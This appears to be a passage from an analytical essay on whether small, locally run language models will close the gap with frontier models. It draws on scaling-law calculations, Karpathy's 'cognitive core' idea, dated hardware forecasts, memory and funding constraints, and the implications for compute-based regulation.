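where 0.85 is the reducible part of the loss at the start. The gap opens because the frontier company improves faster, then closes because it has little left to gain. It is widest at

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

or about 3.3 years. Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, puts the peak at roughly five.

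Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to see to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The answer is about 2.65/ΔL tokens, where ΔL is the difference in loss between the two models. The table shows the results using their values.

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Frontier budget | Loss gap | Tokens the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
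| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 30 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | 220 |

The last budget roughly equals what the world economy produces in a year, so spending can't grow this fast for 20 years. That doesn't affect the conclusion much, because the gap hardly changed when the researchers let the growth in spending slow or stop after five years.

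Judging when a gap becomes unimportant is harder. Even after ten years, the gap is larger than 0.062, which is how much a 4-billion-parameter model gains from training on 36 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' formula.

#### Small budgets and small models

A developer with a fixed budget can train larger models as computing gets cheaper, but a phone limits the size of the model it can run. Having only 4 billion parameters adds about 0.22 to a model's loss, which is more than the widest gap in the table, and extra compute doesn't reduce this penalty. Small models can therefore catch up with larger ones only if better text, training methods or designs also reduce the size penalty.

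Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who spends a fixed amount per token to run a model. They assume that the effective size this user can afford grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices are falling. On that assumption, the user catches up with the frontier much sooner. Without the 1.4-fold gain from hardware, the growth is 6.4-fold a year, so the size needed for a given capability halves every 4.5 months. That is somewhat faster than the rate measured on broad exams, but prices are only a rough guide to size.

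Their own data, which they call sparse, support the argument better when models are compared by price than by size. Models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens closed much of their gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro, while the gap for 7-billion-parameter models seemed to stay constant or grow. The theory predicts that this gap will peak around 2027, which can soon be checked. On Epoch AI's index, the gap for models of about 30 billion parameters was still growing in April 2026.

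### Gaps that never close

A year later, the same researchers and two colleagues narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap must eventually close on any measure with a maximum, such as an exam score. On a measure without a maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective training compute.

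To see why, suppose one developer's compute grows as a^t and another's as b^t, with b larger. The logarithms are t ln a and t ln b, so their difference keeps growing. Taking logarithms again gives a difference of

ln(t ln b) − ln(t ln a) = ln(ln b / ln a)

which doesn't depend on t. Even on a measure that grows this slowly, the gap never closes.

The length of task a model can finish is one such measure. If one failure ruins the task, a small model that fails on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and a large one that fails on 0.1% has the same chance of completing about 690. If both cut their error rates tenfold, the difference in error rates falls from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but the task lengths rise to about 690 and 6,900 steps, so the gap between them grows tenfold.

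Whether small models catch up depends on what people want from them. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the model's code every few hours, wants it to be correct, and will eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models. The other wants to hand over ever longer jobs and will keep paying for the best model. Chess resembles the first case, since a program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion and most players have no use for a stronger one.

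Their proof assumes that better methods reach everyone. If frontier companies keep their data and algorithms secret, small developers will catch up more slowly, but they will still catch up eventually if some progress is shared.

### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects small models to reason well but store little factual knowledge. Willison quotes a 2024 post in which Karpathy wrote that models must get larger before they can get smaller. His reason is that ordinary text mixes reasoning with knowledge, so developers need large models to rewrite it into better training material.

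In June 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), Andrej Karpathy described a "cognitive core" of a few billion parameters that would always be running on every personal computer. That October, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a billion parameters could be enough (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*; also reported in Fortune, 2025). In 20 years, he said, people could have a very productive conversation with a model of that size, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

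Karpathy argues that models are large mainly because web text is so bad. They use most of their capacity to memorize it, and he suspects that relying on those memories makes them worse at unfamiliar problems. He expects developers to use intelligent models to pick out the parts of the text that teach thinking, then distill a small model from a much better one. He would still keep some basic knowledge in the small model, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason on its own.

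Patel found this forecast surprisingly cautious. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b beats the original GPT-4, which had more than a trillion parameters, and suggested that the core might need only tens of millions. Karpathy replied that a model probably needs at least a billion to do anything interesting, but said he didn't know. If his billion-parameter model matched the reasoning of today's trillion-parameter models, the number of parameters needed for that reasoning would fall 1,000-fold over 20 years, halving every two years.

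To explain the idea's appeal, Goedecke asks whether a model with 3 billion parameters or fewer could use all of them for reasoning and look up facts with tools. VibeThinker-3B's math scores suggest that the reasoning part is possible, at least in math.

Bojie Li's results support half of Karpathy's forecast. Li argues that although benchmark scores are rising, models still need as many parameters as before to store obscure facts, because recall of those facts depends on a model's size and hardly at all on its release date. If he is right, a 4-billion-parameter model in 2030 will know about as many obscure facts as one does now. That would seriously limit a model working alone, but would matter much less for a core that can search.

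### Predictions with dates

Some forecasts are specific enough to check. In his talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman (2026) predicts that a 32 GB RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. GLM-5.2 is an open model with 744 billion total parameters, 40 billion of them active. Osman calls his date conservative. He heads a company that helps customers run their own models, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast.

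In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Saagar Pateder expects that by early 2029 an open model running in 16 GB of memory, the amount in an ordinary laptop, will match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks. He thinks equal performance in real use will take another 6 to 12 months.

Yuchen Jin predicts that a gaming PC will run a model of Fable 5's class at a decent speed by the end of 2027. Hesamation (2026) shared Jin's post in August and added that a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, would run Mythos-level models by 2027, though this addition may well be a joke. Jin's example of current progress is a gaming PC running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 142 GB, so most of them must sit outside the graphics card's 32 GB of memory. His prediction therefore allows for a much larger model than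 Osman's.

The table estimates how fast models would have to shrink for each forecast to come true. The RTX 5090 holds 25 to 40 billion parameters, depending on context length. The laptop estimate allows 10 GB for the model, or about 18 billion parameters. Anthropic hasn't published Fable 5's size, so the table assumes between 1 and 10 trillion parameters.

| Forecast or measurement | Size reduction | Halving time | Reduction per year |
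|---|---|---|---|
| Densing Law | – | 3.5 months | 11-fold |
| Osman, late 2027 | 19- to 30-fold | 3.7–4.3 months | 7- to 10-fold |
| Jin, end of 2027 | 4- to 35-fold | 3.5–10 months | 2- to 11-fold |
| Pateder, early 2029 | 56- to 560-fold | 3.5–5.5 months | 4.5- to 11-fold |
| Karpathy, about 2045 | 1,000-fold | 24 months | 1.4-fold |
| Measured on broad exams | – | 5–7 months | 3- to 5-fold |
| Measured on obscure facts | – | 14 months at the fastest | at most 1.8-fold |

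By this measure, Osman's forecast needs faster progress than either the broad exams or his own past example shows. He says that Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models now surpass Llama 3 405B, a 15-fold reduction in size over what he says is about 21 months. That is a halving every 5.4 months, though a still smaller model might also have surpassed Llama 3 405B, which would make the halving time shorter.

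But his forecast is easier to meet than the parameter count suggests, because GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A dense 40-billion-parameter model would use as much computation per token as GLM-5.2 does, so his forecast requires a large reduction in memory but none in computation. Qwen3.6-27B already shows a similar reduction on coding tests.

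In early 2026, the best open models trailed the frontier by about four months on Epoch AI's index, and a model that fits on a gaming graphics card trailed it by 10 or 11 months. If those lags hold, a model that runs on such a card should match GLM-5.2 on benchmarks in the first half of 2027, well before Osman's date.

The same index allows a rough check on the Fable 5 forecasts. In April 2026, the best model of about 30 billion parameters, a size that fits on a gaming card, scored 145. Models of that size have gained 11 to 12.5 points a year. If Fable 5 was on the frontier's trend line when Anthropic released it in June, it would score about 161. Gaming-card models would reach that score in the second half of 2027, in time for Jin's prediction. Laptop models half that size would reach it about six months later, in early 2028, a year ahead of Pateder's date. However, Fable 5 may be well above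 the trend line, and the index is weak evidence of how a small model would handle a long programming job.

Osman had predicted in December that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one workstation graphics card, and he says this had happened by March. He doesn't name a test, so nobody can check the claim. His new prediction will have the same problem unless someone decides in advance which tests count.

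### Demand, memory and money

#### Who needs a better small model?

Pateder writes that Fable 5 is no better than earlier models at helping him plan a dinner, and he suspects that most everyday use wouldn't benefit from a smarter model. This is good for small models, which can do more and more everyday tasks, but it also weakens the reason to improve them further. Once a phone's assistant can handle messages, recipes and directions, a manufacturer may prefer a faster model that uses less battery over one that scores higher on science exams.

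Companies have other reasons to run their own models. Osman expects cloud providers to stop subsidizing tokens and to place more limits on their models, which would make owning hardware more attractive. A company that keeps its own copy of a model can also adapt it, and no provider can withdraw it.

#### Memory

Devices have gained little memory recently. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over those two years, the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but doubling a score doesn't mean doubling intelligence. The index stops at 100, so the score can double only once more, to 94. Some of the gain came from compression, since the newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits on the laptop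 only in a version that stores many of its parameters at about 2 bits each.

The RTX 5090 gaming card has a third more memory than the RTX 4090. On broad exams, that extra memory raises scores as much as two or three months of progress in models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* lists 12 GB of memory for both the iPhone 17 Pro and the Galaxy S26 Ultra, and a model has to share that memory with the phone's other software.

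Reuters reported in August 2026 that the chief executive of SK Hynix, a large maker of memory chips, expects the current memory shortage to last through 2030. If it does, manufacturers will have good reason not to add memory to phones and laptops. Small models could still get better at reasoning, since they have done so on nearly unchanged hardware. The shortage would limit their factual knowledge more, because that depends mainly on how many parameters a device can hold.

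A shortage also makes Pateder's forecast less cautious than he suggests. He assumes no progress in laptop hardware and calls this conservative, but he also expects a $1,000 laptop to be enough. If memory gets more expensive, the model could arrive on time but need a laptop that costs more than $1,000. Osman says that RTX 3090 cards, a 2020 design, already sell for more than their original price.

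#### Who pays for open models?

Anyone can download an open model for free, so its developer needs another way to earn money from it. Osman wants companies to buy their own hardware with the money they now spend on cloud subscriptions. He argues that this demand would encourage developers to keep releasing open models. He also calls for licenses that support them but doesn't propose one. But the money would go to hardware makers first. NVIDIA has a reason to fund open models because it sells the chips they run on, but a company that only develops models would need license fees or some other product.

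Small models also depend on spending on frontier models, since much of their reasoning ability comes from larger teacher models. Fogelson and colleagues point out that on measures with a maximum, heavy investment gives only a temporary lead. If cheap models take over most of the paying work soon after each frontier release, investors may stop funding the large models that small ones learn from. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to justify the spending. That is more likely to continue if customers value long, difficult tasks, where frontier models keep their advantage.

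### What continued gains would mean for compute-based rules

Some governments use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. Gundlach and colleagues cite thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union. Small models fall below both thresholds. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, and training a 40-billion-parameter model on the same text would take just under 10²⁵. These figures exclude the compute that went into a teacher model and the compute a model uses to reason about each answer.

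If small models keep improving, they will gain abilities that only regulated models have today. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may not be enough to keep such abilities from spreading. They suggest either much more monitoring or rules that cover data, algorithms and new research instead of compute. They also describe a "governance window", the period when only a few large organizations have a given ability. Those organizations can use the period to develop safeguards, but they can also use it to accumulate power.

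Fogelson and colleagues think compute limits would only delay abilities that become dangerous at a fixed level, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. The recent lag for models that run on a gaming card suggests a delay of about a year, perhaps longer for abilities that depend on obscure facts. Compute limits could have a more lasting effect where harm keeps growing with capability, for example where greater capability lets an attacker reach more targets at once.
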